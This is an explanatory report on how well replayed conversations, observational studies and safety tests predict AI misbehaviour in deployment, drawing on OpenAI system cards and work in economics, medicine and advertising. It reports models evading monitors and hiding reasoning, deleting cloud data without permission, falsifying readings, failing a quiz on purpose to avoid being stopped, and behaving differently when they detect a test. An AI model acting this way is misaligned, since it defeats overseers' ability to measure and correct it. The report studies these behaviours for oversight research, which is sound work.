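A forecast can be wrong because people bring different requests to the new model, or because the simulation differs from the live product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. If the simulation were perfect, this would reproduce GPT-5.4's actual rates. The forecast's error then splits into two factors:

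r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor on the right is the prefix error, which comes from using GPT-5.2's conversations in place of GPT-5.4's. The second is the environment error, which comes from the simulation itself. The two errors can cancel out. If the old prefixes double a rate and the simulation halves it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

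The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without the errors it introduced, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed that software. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reported median environment errors of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT.

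The small prefix error means that conversations with one GPT-5 model were a reasonable substitute for conversations with the next. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same for a model with new abilities or tools. They suggest using the most recent conversations available, because misbehaviour rates drift even when the model stays the same.

Comparing two simulations removes the environment error if that error affects both models equally. The simulated rate of hateful content rose from 14.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4. Both figures were lower than the rates in real use, but the real rate also rose.

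In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI used replayed conversations to predict that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 40% increase, and that disallowed mental health responses would fall by roughly 40%. OpenAI tested for significance at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories, so with ten categories and no real changes, one would be expected to appear significant by chance.

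OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. A developer that keeps improving its method can therefore keep postponing step 5. Running the old simulation alongside the new one for one more release would avoid this delay.

### Whether the model can tell

Replayed conversations also look less like tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour in real conversations, in simulations and in traditional tests, and asked it to classify each as real use or a test. They also searched its written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for metagaming (reasoning about how its work will be graded or monitored).

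| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as of real ones. The other two rates in the simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. In the traditional tests, the model often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

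The low rates are encouraging, but the second and third measures detect only what a model writes. The comparison also had GPT-5.2 replay its own conversations, whereas a new model might detect that the earlier replies in a prefix differ in style from its own.

### Agents and simulated tools

Agents are much harder to replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or edit files, and by the time of the replay those files have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the study is meant to predict.

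Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model make up the tools' responses. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used GPT-5.4 as a coding agent and replayed them with GPT-5.5. The model that simulated the tools could consult

- the original session, so that it could repeat the recorded response when the new agent made the same call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
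- a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions
- network services, in read-only form.

To measure realism, they showed a GPT-5.4-based judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would pick the simulated one as real half the time. It did so in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had none of the four kinds of help and in 49.5% when it had all four.

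This shows that the simulation fooled one judge, GPT-5.4. The researchers had improved both the simulator's and the judge's instructions over eight rounds, and a more capable model might detect differences that this one missed. In the GPT-5.6 card, where GPT-5.6 Sol was both agent and judge, the simulated sessions won 42% of the time.

Matching rates of misbehaviour would be better evidence. OpenAI found that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, the misalignment rates were just about within the margin of error of those in the real sessions. Later simulations predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of the model.

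In a later post on measuring alignment, OpenAI cautions that inconsistent tool responses can reveal to a model that its environment is artificial and change how it behaves, even when the task came from real use. It expects models to get better at spotting these inconsistencies. Real tools also behave strangely at times. In a forum discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues, one participant said that errors, or a file that had changed since the model last read it, seem to make models suspect they are being tested, in both real and simulated use.

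### What a replay can miss

The main study simulated only one reply per conversation. Simulating several turns in preliminary experiments did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were also about single replies. Checking replies one at a time may miss a model that gradually persuades a user to depend on it, or an agent that causes harm through a series of small steps.

Users also adapt to what a model can do. Once they learn that it can manage their email, they ask it to, and no earlier conversation contains such requests. A replay can't include tools that didn't exist when people wrote the messages, which limits its use for studying transfer.

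Replay can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky prefixes and giving each one less weight. This would help with failures that existing prefixes can trigger, but not with failures that occur only when the model has a new tool.

Many of the graders depend on reading the model's reasoning. For instance, a claim counts as a fabricated fact when the model presents it as true although its reasoning indicates that it is not. If a model stopped writing down its doubts, the measured rate of fabrication would fall even if the model were no more honest.

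OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to try. Some of the drop in flags may therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Astra probably did improve, since OpenAI also found fewer destructive actions in separate tests, but we can't tell from the simulation alone by how much.

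OpenAI trained the models, chose the conversations, built the graders from its own models and scored its own forecasts. Outsiders can't repeat the main study because the conversations are private.

### A version with public conversations

The public WildChat dataset gives outsiders a partial alternative to private logs. It contains a million conversations from people who used ChatGPT models for free in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the misbehaviour rates with those in real use. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would do better in a given category were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50%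 for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though the conversations predated the model by years. But prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories closest to agent work as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they offer little evidence about long tasks with tools.

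Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error on misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Anthropic's automated testing tool, Petri, had also ranked 11 of these models, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. They acknowledge that their judge may favour other OpenAI models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

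### Replaying a model from before safety training

The same method could estimate the effect of safety training. Researchers would take one version of a model without the training and one with it, have both reply to the same n prefixes, and grade the replies. The estimate is

τ̂ = (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ(0) − Yᵢ(1)]

where Yᵢ(0) and Yᵢ(1) are the outcomes on prefix i without and with the training. This supplies the comparison that deployment logs lack. If the untrained version misbehaved on 400 of 100,000 prefixes and the trained one on 100, the estimated effect would be 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.02.

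To test for transfer, the prefixes would have to come from a setting that the training didn't cover. If a company had trained a model for safety only in chat, it could replay sessions from a coding agent, using simulated tools so that the version without safety training couldn't damage anything. Both versions should run without external filters, which can hide a model's own misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll's rates describe OpenAI's whole system, so a filter may have hidden some of the models' misbehaviour there.

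Choosing the untrained version is difficult. The Astra card describes alignment improvements from the data used in the first stage of training to the grading used in the last, so no single saved copy is likely to predate all of them. A copy saved just before one stage would show the effect of that stage, including anything it taught the model besides safety. The company could get a cleaner comparison by repeating the stage without the safety examples, but this would be more expensive.

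The prefixes also contain replies from a model that has had safety training. Its earlier refusals might lead the untrained version to refuse too, which would make the training look less effective than it is. Researchers could check for this by repeating the analysis with only the first message of each conversation.

Williams and colleagues compared only released models, and the two system cards compared each new model with its predecessor. All of these models had been through safety training, so the results don't show its effect. But for the coding comparison in the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI ran two models on identical prefixes, and it could use the same method with a copy from before safety training in place of one of them. Outsiders could try this on a small scale by having open-weight models from before and after refusal training, like those of Nawal and colleagues, answer WildChat prefixes.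 That would measure the effect in ordinary chat, but testing transfer to agents would need public logs of agent work.

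## How well observational studies matched randomised ones in other fields

Economists, medical researchers and advertisers have long been able to check observational estimates against experiments. In a within-study comparison, researchers use observational data to re-estimate an effect that a randomised experiment has measured, then calculate the difference between the two estimates. In the classic version, they keep the experiment's treated group but replace its control group with people from another dataset.

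### What counts as agreement

Suppose an experiment finds that a safety update lowers misbehaviour by 10 percentage points, while an analysis of logs puts the reduction at 3 points. The estimates agree in sign, since both favour the update, but they disagree in size, since one is less than a third of the other. Whether they agree within the margin of error depends on their standard errors. If these are 4 points for the experiment and 1 point for the logs, the standardised difference is

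(10 − 3) / √(4² + 1²) ≈ 1.7

Researchers usually count a standardised difference below 1.96 as agreement, because chance alone could plausibly produce it. If the experiment had been much larger, with a standard error of 1 point, the standardised difference would be about 5, and the same two estimates would count as disagreeing. An observational estimate is therefore more likely to pass this test when the experiment is small and imprecise.

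Rank agreement compares a set of effects, so it can't show whether any one estimate is the right size. An observational method that doubled every effect would still rank them all correctly and correlate perfectly with the experiments. Its estimates would be good enough to choose the best of five updates, but not to decide whether one of them makes an agent safe enough to release.

Medical researchers often compare observational studies with randomised trials using a ratio of ratios. If a drug is estimated to multiply the risk of death by 0.80 in a trial and by 0.88 in hospital records, the ratio of ratios is 0.88/0.80, or 1.1. Reviews average this figure over many pairs of studies, so large errors in opposite directions can cancel out and leave an average close to 1.

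### Job training

*Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) made the method famous. In the mid-1970s a US programme, the National Supported Work Demonstration, gave temporary jobs to people with poor prospects, such as women on welfare and men who had left school early or been in prison. It chose among qualified applicants at random, and it raised later annual earnings by $851 for women and $886 for men.

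LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from two large national datasets. The men in these datasets had earned about $19,000 and $14,000 in 1975, before the training, compared with $3,000 for the trainees. LaLonde also tried smaller groups that looked more like the trainees, which made six comparison groups for the men. After adjustment for all the recorded characteristics, including earlier earnings, the six estimates of the effect on men ranged from a loss of $1,228 to a gain of $1,466, and four had the wrong sign.

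An economist without the experiment would have tried to reject bad estimates using checks such as a negative control, in this case the groups' earnings before the training. LaLonde found a comparison group of women that passed this check but still gave an effect about 3.5 times the experimental one. Another estimate for women differed from the experimental result by only $19, but a careful economist would have rejected it because it failed the check.

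Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, replied that most people in the national datasets did not belong in the comparison. They calculated each person's propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with those characteristics would be in the programme, and dropped everyone who scored lower than the lowest-scoring trainee. This removed 12,611 of the 15,992 men in the larger dataset. They also used only men whose 1974 earnings or employment they could establish. For these men, the experimental effect was $1,794, and Dehejia and Wahba's nonexperimental estimates ranged from $1,473 to $1,774.

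The match is striking, but the estimates were imprecise. The $1,774 estimate had a standard error of $1,152, so its 95% interval ran from a loss of about $480 to a gain of about $4,030. The match also depended on including 1974 earnings. When Dehejia and Wahba left them out and grouped men by propensity score, estimates from one national dataset stayed between $1,234 and $1,588, while those from the other fell to between −$1,023 and $482. They point out that a researcher with no experiment could have taken this disagreement as a sign that an important variable was missing.

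Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reanalysed the data with ten methods, several of them based on machine learning. Once they had restricted the comparison to similar people, the choice of method made little difference. With one national dataset the estimates clustered around the experimental result. With the other they were all negative, although the experiment gave a gain of $306 for the same trainees. (Both figures were too imprecise for the difference to be statistically significant.)

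Imbens and Xu then estimated the "effect" of the training on earnings in 1975, before it began. Every method produced a large loss, even with the dataset that had given estimates close to the experiment's. Those estimates could still be right, because the main analysis adjusted for 1975 earnings and this test could not. But the test leaves little reason to trust them other than their agreement with the experiment, which a researcher without an experiment could not check. Imbens and Xu suspect that this agreement gave people false confidence in the newer methods.

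In the experiment, the estimated effects on men with particular characteristics ranged from a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817. The observational estimates ranged from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102, although the observational estimate of the average effect was about right. Similarly, a method could get the average effect of safety training across all settings right and still be badly wrong about its effect on agents.

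### Medicine

Many medical researchers now use target trial emulation, in which they write down the trial they would have liked to run, including who could join, which treatments it would compare and when follow-up would start, and then apply that plan to existing records. Finke's *In Praise of Observational Evidence* gives an example of an error this can prevent. Some observational studies had suggested that statins, which lower cholesterol, protect against cancer. These studies classified people by how long they took the drug, so a person had to stay free of cancer for years to count as a long-term user. A 2019 emulation with 733,804 people avoided this mistake and found no protection.

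The RCT-DUPLICATE project (2023) tested the approach on 32 drug trials, using three databases of US insurance claims. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, a later analysis by Heyard and colleagues, notes that the project chose trials that mattered to regulators and whose main features could be measured in claims data. These were therefore fairly favourable cases. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between the trial and database results. The correlation was 0.93 in the 16 cases where the database study could follow the trial's design most closely, although the project made this split in an exploratory analysis after seeing the results.

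Heyard and colleagues found that three features of the trials explained much of the disagreement:

- Treatment began in hospital, which claims data do not show.
- Patients stopped some of their existing medicines when they entered the trial, which is unusual in ordinary care.
- The drug took a long time to work, and patients outside trials often take a drug for a shorter time.

In each of these cases, the trial and the database study measured the effects of somewhat different treatments, which is not confounding, so both results could be correct. A gap between an experiment and an observational study measures bias only if both aim to estimate the same effect.

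Wang and colleagues later reviewed 106 pairs of trials and emulations from 49 studies, including many from RCT-DUPLICATE, and counted 62 pairs as close emulations.

| Measure of agreement | All 106 pairs | 62 close emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Standardised difference below 1.96 | 79% | 87% |
| Emulation's estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 69% | 79% |
| Same direction and same verdict on statistical significance | 50% | 58% |

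The average ratio of ratios was 0.97, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 1.03, so the emulations did not consistently err in one direction. But in about two-fifths of the pairs, the emulation's estimate differed from the trial's by more than 20%. The same studies agreed with the trials half the time by one measure and four-fifths of the time by another.

These figures may also be too favourable, because every emulation was done after the trial's results were published, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol. Researchers who know the trial's result may stop adjusting their analysis once they match it, or leave a failed emulation unpublished. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier review by Hemkens and colleagues of observational studies published before the corresponding trials. In its 16 comparisons, the average ratio of ratios for deaths was 1.31, and the observational studies markedly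 overestimated the benefits of treatment. Like the researchers in those earlier studies, an AI developer with logs but no experiment has no randomised result to check against.

Broader reviews, which include observational studies of every kind, show a similar pattern. *Randomized controlled trials*, an article on vascular surgery, describes a 2014 review for Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence. The 2014 review drew on 1,583 meta-analyses covering 228 conditions and found little evidence of a significant difference between observational and randomised estimates. *Meta-analyses of Adverse Effects Data Derived from Randomised Controlled Trials* (Golder, Loke and Bland, 2011) found no average difference in estimates of treatments' harms, which are perhaps the closest medical equivalent to AI misbehaviour.

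The individual comparisons are less reassuring than the averages. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* covers 29 reviews of medicines and also reports no significant difference on average. However, 43.2% of its comparisons showed differences it classes as extreme, and 17.6% showed statistically significant differences in opposite directions. In kidney medicine, *Systematic differences in effect estimates between observational studies and randomized control trials* reports no significant difference in 48 of 56 meta-analyses, but the median meta-analysis had only three randomised trials, so many of the meta-analyses could have missed a large difference.

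Observational studies can fail to match trials even when they use a large database. Researchers at Oxford's Nuffield Department of Women's & Reproductive Health applied four methods, one of them a deep learning model, to the records of more than 1.6 million people with heart failure. Trials have shown that beta-blockers help such patients live longer and that digoxin makes no difference to survival. In the researchers' analysis of the records, beta-blockers looked neutral or harmful, and digoxin looked harmful. All four methods gave the right answers on simulated data that contained every relevant fact about the patients. The researchers concluded that the real records lacked information that had influenced the doctors' decisions, such as how frail a patient seemed.

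### Advertising on Facebook

Online advertising is the closest of these fields to AI deployment, because software decides who gets the treatment and a company logs the results. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 randomised experiments that advertisers had run on Facebook, up from 15 in a 2019 study by Gordon and others. In each experiment, Facebook could show the ad to a test group but not to a control group. For the observational estimates, the researchers ignored the control group and compared users in the test group who saw the ad with those who did not.

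These users differed because Facebook's software tries to show people ads they are likely to respond to. To correct for this, the researchers used more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's own estimates of how likely the user was to respond. They tried double machine learning and a method that compares users with similar propensity scores. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the ads appeared to increase each outcome.

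| Outcome | Experiments | Double machine learning | Propensity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The double machine learning estimates of the three medians had the right sign and order but were about three to five times too large. The propensity-score method, the preferred method in the 2019 study, did worse.

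Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook holds an automated auction every time it has space for an ad, and the result depends on details at that moment, such as the competing bids. Advertising platforms typically don't keep these details, partly because storing them for billions of auctions a day would be very expensive. Without them, researchers couldn't explain why a user saw the ad, even with 5,000 facts about that user. The estimates were somewhat more accurate for campaigns aimed at a broad audience than for those aimed at people who had probably already dealt with the advertiser.

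### Whether anyone can predict the failures

Finke argues that people overrate the danger of confounding. Experiments are expensive and sometimes unethical, and an observational study with enough cases can give better evidence than a small experiment if the researchers can make a good case that they have recorded every confounder. For example, one emulation compared two Covid vaccines in groups of 902,235 people each, a comparison the manufacturers had little reason to pay for. Most of the medical evidence supports Finke's view. A careful emulation is more likely than not to agree with its trial within the margin of error.

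A developer deciding whether to release a model needs one particular estimate to be right, but nobody has found a dependable way to tell good estimates from bad ones. Wang and colleagues tried to predict the gaps between observational and randomised results from the features of each study, and their final model explained only about 10% of the variation. Checks on earlier outcomes help, but mostly by exposing bad studies. LaLonde's group of women passed such a check, and the estimate was still wrong. Imbens and Xu have more confidence in a study of lottery winners that had six years of earlier earnings to test against, but there was no experiment to confirm its result.

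When observational studies matched randomised ones, both covered the same kind of people and measured the same outcome, and the records contained most of what had influenced the choice of treatment. AI usage logs only partly meet these conditions.

**The observational study and the trial should cover the same population.** Wang and colleagues describe two emulations in which 98.8% of the patients were men, compared with 66% in the trials, and both results differed from the tr
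ials' by more than chance would explain. AI logs can meet this condition when the experiment and the records come from the same product. For example, if a company randomly assigns models to some ChatGPT conversations, it can compare the result with other ChatGPT conversations from the same weeks. The logs don't meet the condition if the company uses them to draw conclusions about agents that other businesses have built on its models.

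AI researchers can measure the same outcome in experiments and in ordinary use by applying the same grader to every response. This gives them an advantage over medical researchers, who often have to infer an illness from an insurance claim. They also need the same safeguards in both settings. Delayed harm is harder to measure, as it was in medicine. If an agent writes code that fails a month later, neither the session log nor a short experiment will show the damage.

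**Records of why each model was chosen.** When a router picks the model, the company could in principle record everything that went into the decision. Facebook controlled the software that made its decisions but didn't keep the necessary details, so AI companies would have to set up this recording in advance. When a person picks the model, the log may not include the reason, just as a medical record may not include a doctor's impression of a patient's frailty.

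Facebook's logs could not contain all the wishes and circumstances that affect whether someone buys a product, but an AI model's reply has no such hidden influences if the log holds its whole input, as Jin and Syrgkanis pointed out. Adjustment could therefore work better for single chat replies than it did for advertising, though agents' logs may not be complete enough.

An AI company could repeat LaLonde's exercise to test whether adjusted usage logs give the same result as an experiment. It would randomly assign a small share of conversations to one of two released models and let users and routers choose as usual for the rest. It would then compare the difference in misbehaviour between the two models in the experiment with the difference estimated from the adjusted logs. This would test the adjustment only for pairs of released models. No AI company appears to have published such a comparison.

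## How well AI safety tests match behaviour in deployment

Researchers can also directly compare how well a model behaves in a safety test and in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) did this for six models at OpenAI and found that all six behaved worse in the test.

### The warnings study

The test gives an agent a warning partway through a long task and records whether the agent heeds it. For comparison, Hsu and Arnesen found similar situations in logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with identifying details removed. The gap for each model is the difference between its success rates in the test and in the logs.

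Infobae, an Argentine news outlet, reports that success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in production (real use). Depending on the model, models mentioned a test in their written reasoning in 57.0 to 83.7% of test attempts and 4.6 to 23.5% of production cases. OpenAI found it somewhat surprising that success rates were lower in the test, since one would expect models to behave better when they know they are being tested.

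Success in the test depended heavily on what the model thought the test was for. The success rate was 46.1% overall, 61.3% in attempts where the model worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% where it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. A model that suspects prompt injection has a reason to ignore the warning, because the warning might be part of the attack.

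These percentages don't prove that the belief caused the failures, because nobody assigned the beliefs. A clearly worded warning could both lead a model to the right guess and be easier to obey. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment in which they varied what they told the agents about the test. Telling agents only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective and telling them an incorrect one changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

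The experiment shows that stating an objective can change the result. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the models' own guesses, because telling an agent that a test is about respecting warnings comes close to telling it to respect them. Wrong guesses may also explain only part of the gap. If every attempt had succeeded as often as those with the right guess, the overall rate would have risen by about 15 points, which is more than the smallest gap but less than half of the largest. The rise could have been bigger for the models with the largest gaps, because they named a wrong objective most often.

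### Why the gap does not measure confounding

Hsu and Arnesen compared two success rates for the same model. Neither rate estimates an effect, so this was not a within-study comparison. The test and the Codex cases also differ in several ways, and the gap between the two rates reflects all of these differences.

One reason test and production results can differ is the mix of tasks. Suppose a model respects every plainly worded warning and 40% of ambiguous ones. If the test contains only ambiguous warnings and half of those in production are plain, the model will respect 40% of warnings in the test and 70% in production. That is a gap of 30 points, even though the model treats each kind of warning the same way in both settings. According to Infobae, Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that their matching of test and production cases is approximate.

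The choice of production cases could also bias the comparison, because the researchers had to identify comparable situations in the logs. Warnings that an agent discussed at length may be easier to find than warnings it ignored without comment, which would make agents look safer in production than they are.

A third difference is that a model may recognise that it is being tested, but preventing this would not necessarily make its behaviour in tests match its behaviour in deployment. *A Framework for Eval Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model that mistakes a test for a real job designing a company's security system. If the company then uses the model for a different kind of security work, the test may still predict its behaviour poorly.

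For a developer choosing between models, a large gap is not always a problem. Write g(m) for model m's success rate in production minus its success rate in the test. For two models A and B,

(difference between A and B in production) − (difference between A and B in the test) = g(A) − g(B)

The gap between test and production results ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 points across models, so the test misstates the difference between the two models at the extremes by 27.2 points. If the model with the largest gap trailed the one with the smallest by 20 points in the test, it would lead by about 7 in production. If every model had a gap of 20 points, the test would understate all their results but still give the right difference between any two.

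Even those 27.2 points can't be attributed to confounding alone. Users may have chosen the two models for different Codex work, but the matching may also have been better for one model, and one model may have misread the test more often. OpenAI would need a within-study comparison of models on Codex tasks to isolate confounding.

### What six models can show about a ranking

OpenAI says that models that scored better on the warnings test tended to do better in production, which suggests that the test is still useful for comparing models. But this evidence is weak because it comes from only six models.

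With only six models, the ranking on a safety test can closely match the ranking in production by chance. Six models form 15 pairs and can be ranked in 720 ways. If test scores had no connection with production behaviour, every production ranking would be equally likely. The two rankings would then put at least 12 of the 15 pairs in the same order in 49 of the 720 cases, or about 7% of the time, and at least 11 pairs about 14% of the time.

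A correlation has the same problem. Its approximate 95% interval runs from

tanh(z − 1.96/√(n − 3)) to tanh(z + 1.96/√(n − 3))

where n is the number of models, z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], and r is the observed correlation. With six models and a correlation of 0.8, the interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.98. The true relationship could be almost perfect or absent. With 30 models, the same correlation would give an interval from about 0.62 to 0.90.

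The calculation also wrongly treats models from one company as unrelated. If newer models do better at most things, they will do better both in the test and in production, so the two rankings will agree even if the test can't predict which of two models of the same age will do better in production. A broad trend across generations helps least with the comparison developers usually need to make, between a new model and the one just before it.

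In July 2026 OpenAI made a stronger claim about a different set of tests. After incidents with a new model that works on long tasks, it paused the model's use inside the company and built tests from the failures. It reports that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. This is closer to evidence of transfer because it concerns a change in one model. But OpenAI had also rebuilt its safeguards to monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions, which could have made the deployed system safer even if the extra training had no effect.

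### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness has become a common explanation for differences between models' behaviour in tests and in deployment, partly because models are good at telling the two apart. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which nine models sorted 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All nine models labelled transcripts as tests too often.

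Some of this ability is just recognising a familiar format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on chat transcripts with 37 open-weight models, and the best scored 0.714. They then used prompts in which some tests looked like casual chat and some real requests looked like exam questions. The best score fell to 0.622, and two models that had done fairly well did no better than guessing.

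A model can also recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the open-weight models it surveyed almost never mentioned being tested in scenarios about agents misbehaving, and warns that a model may act on a suspicion it never writes down. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe.

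Anthropic therefore also looks for awareness of being tested in a model's internal activity. In its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these figures don't show the direction or size of the change in behaviour.

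A test's accuracy depends on both how often the model recognises that it is being tested and how much that awareness changes its behaviour. If a is the share of test cases in which the model is aware, and awareness changes its misbehaviour rate in those cases by d, then the test's overall rate is off by a × d. If a is 43%, the test would understate misbehaviour by 4.3 percentage points if awareness lowered it by 10 points, and overstate it by 4.3 if awareness raised it by 10. If awareness made the model more careful in some cases and less careful in others, the errors could cancel out. Nayan and colleagues found that the models best at telling tests from real chats were the least affected by changes in how a harmful request was framed (a correlation of −0.79). How often a model recognises a test is therefore a poor guide to how much that recognition changes its behaviour.

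In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI distinguishes evaluation awareness from metagaming. A model can reason about graders without deciding whether it is in a test. It can also recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the grader rewards obedience. The warnings study found a similar mistake.

In the same post, OpenAI reports a rare comparison between the released version of o3, a reasoning model, and a copy saved before any safety training. The comparison includes two tests. In one, an agent records readings that exceed a limit and can falsify them to avoid a penalty. In the other, a model learns that a high score on a quiz will stop its deployment, so it has a reason to fail on purpose.

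| Test | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after | Metagaming before | Metagaming after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying readings | 95.2% | 0.7% | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Failing a quiz on purpose | 1.7% | 10.8% | 23.5% | 54.5% |

These changes reflect everything OpenAI did to o3 between the two versions, so they only roughly estimate the effect of safety training. In the first test, the effect appears very large. But metagaming also nearly disappeared from the model's reasoning, and OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model was behaving well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. In the second test, misbehaviour rose by 9 points. Neither test has a matching result from real use, where agents rarely meet such situations.

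OpenAI found that metagaming was rare in ordinary traffic. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. The warnings study found rates hundreds of times higher, from 4.6 to 23.5%. The studies covered different models and counted different things, but the choice of cases probably also contributed to the gap, because Hsu and Arnesen looked for production situations that resembled their test.

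### Experiments that change only the framing

Researchers can isolate the effect of test awareness by keeping a request the same and changing only the words that make it look like a test. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open-weight models 200 harmful requests, each in its original form and in four other framings. Another language model judged whether each response complied.

| Framing | Average share of harmful requests that models complied with |
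|---|---|
| Original request | 18.0% |
| Presented as a real situation | 12.2% |
| With a statement that a grader will assess the response | 13.2% |

The models became more cautious when told that a grader would assess them, as people worried about evaluation awareness would predict. They became slightly more cautious still when told that the situation was real. The other two framings left the average almost unchanged, at 18.1%, so extra words alone did not cause the drop. Perhaps both statements made the request seem more serious.

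On average, compliance was one percentage point higher with the grader than in the "real" situation, which does not support Nayan and colleagues' warning that test results overstate how safely models behave in deployment. Individual models varied much more. Of the 140 comparisons between a new framing and the original, 21 were statistically significant, and describing a request as hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points. Grading with a keyword search instead of the judge would have found only one significant difference.

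In a second experiment, one small model received 2,587 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the task was presented as real or hypothetical. Clear refusals fell from 16.5% in the real version to 10.7% in the hypothetical one, but compliance hardly changed (11.2% and 11.4%), because ambiguous answers made up most of the difference. Signs of evaluation awareness in the model's reasoning rose only from 1.7% to 3.9%. Unless the model was often aware of being evaluated without showing it in its reasoning, something else about the hypothetical wording must explain most of the drop in refusals.

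They also directly altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B. Pushing it towards the pattern associated with deployment made harmful requests 7.5 percentage points less likely to succeed, and pushing it towards the pattern associated with tests made them 7.5 points more likely to succeed. Random changes of the same strength had no such effect. This result agrees with the warnings study, in which models also did worse in tests.

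Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, by Fadelli, describes a study in which Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule to set aside a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when they read that someone might monitor their answers. The average increase ranged from about 5 points in one model to about 50 in another. Obeying such a rule is not necessarily safer, so the study measures sensitivity to oversight more than safety.

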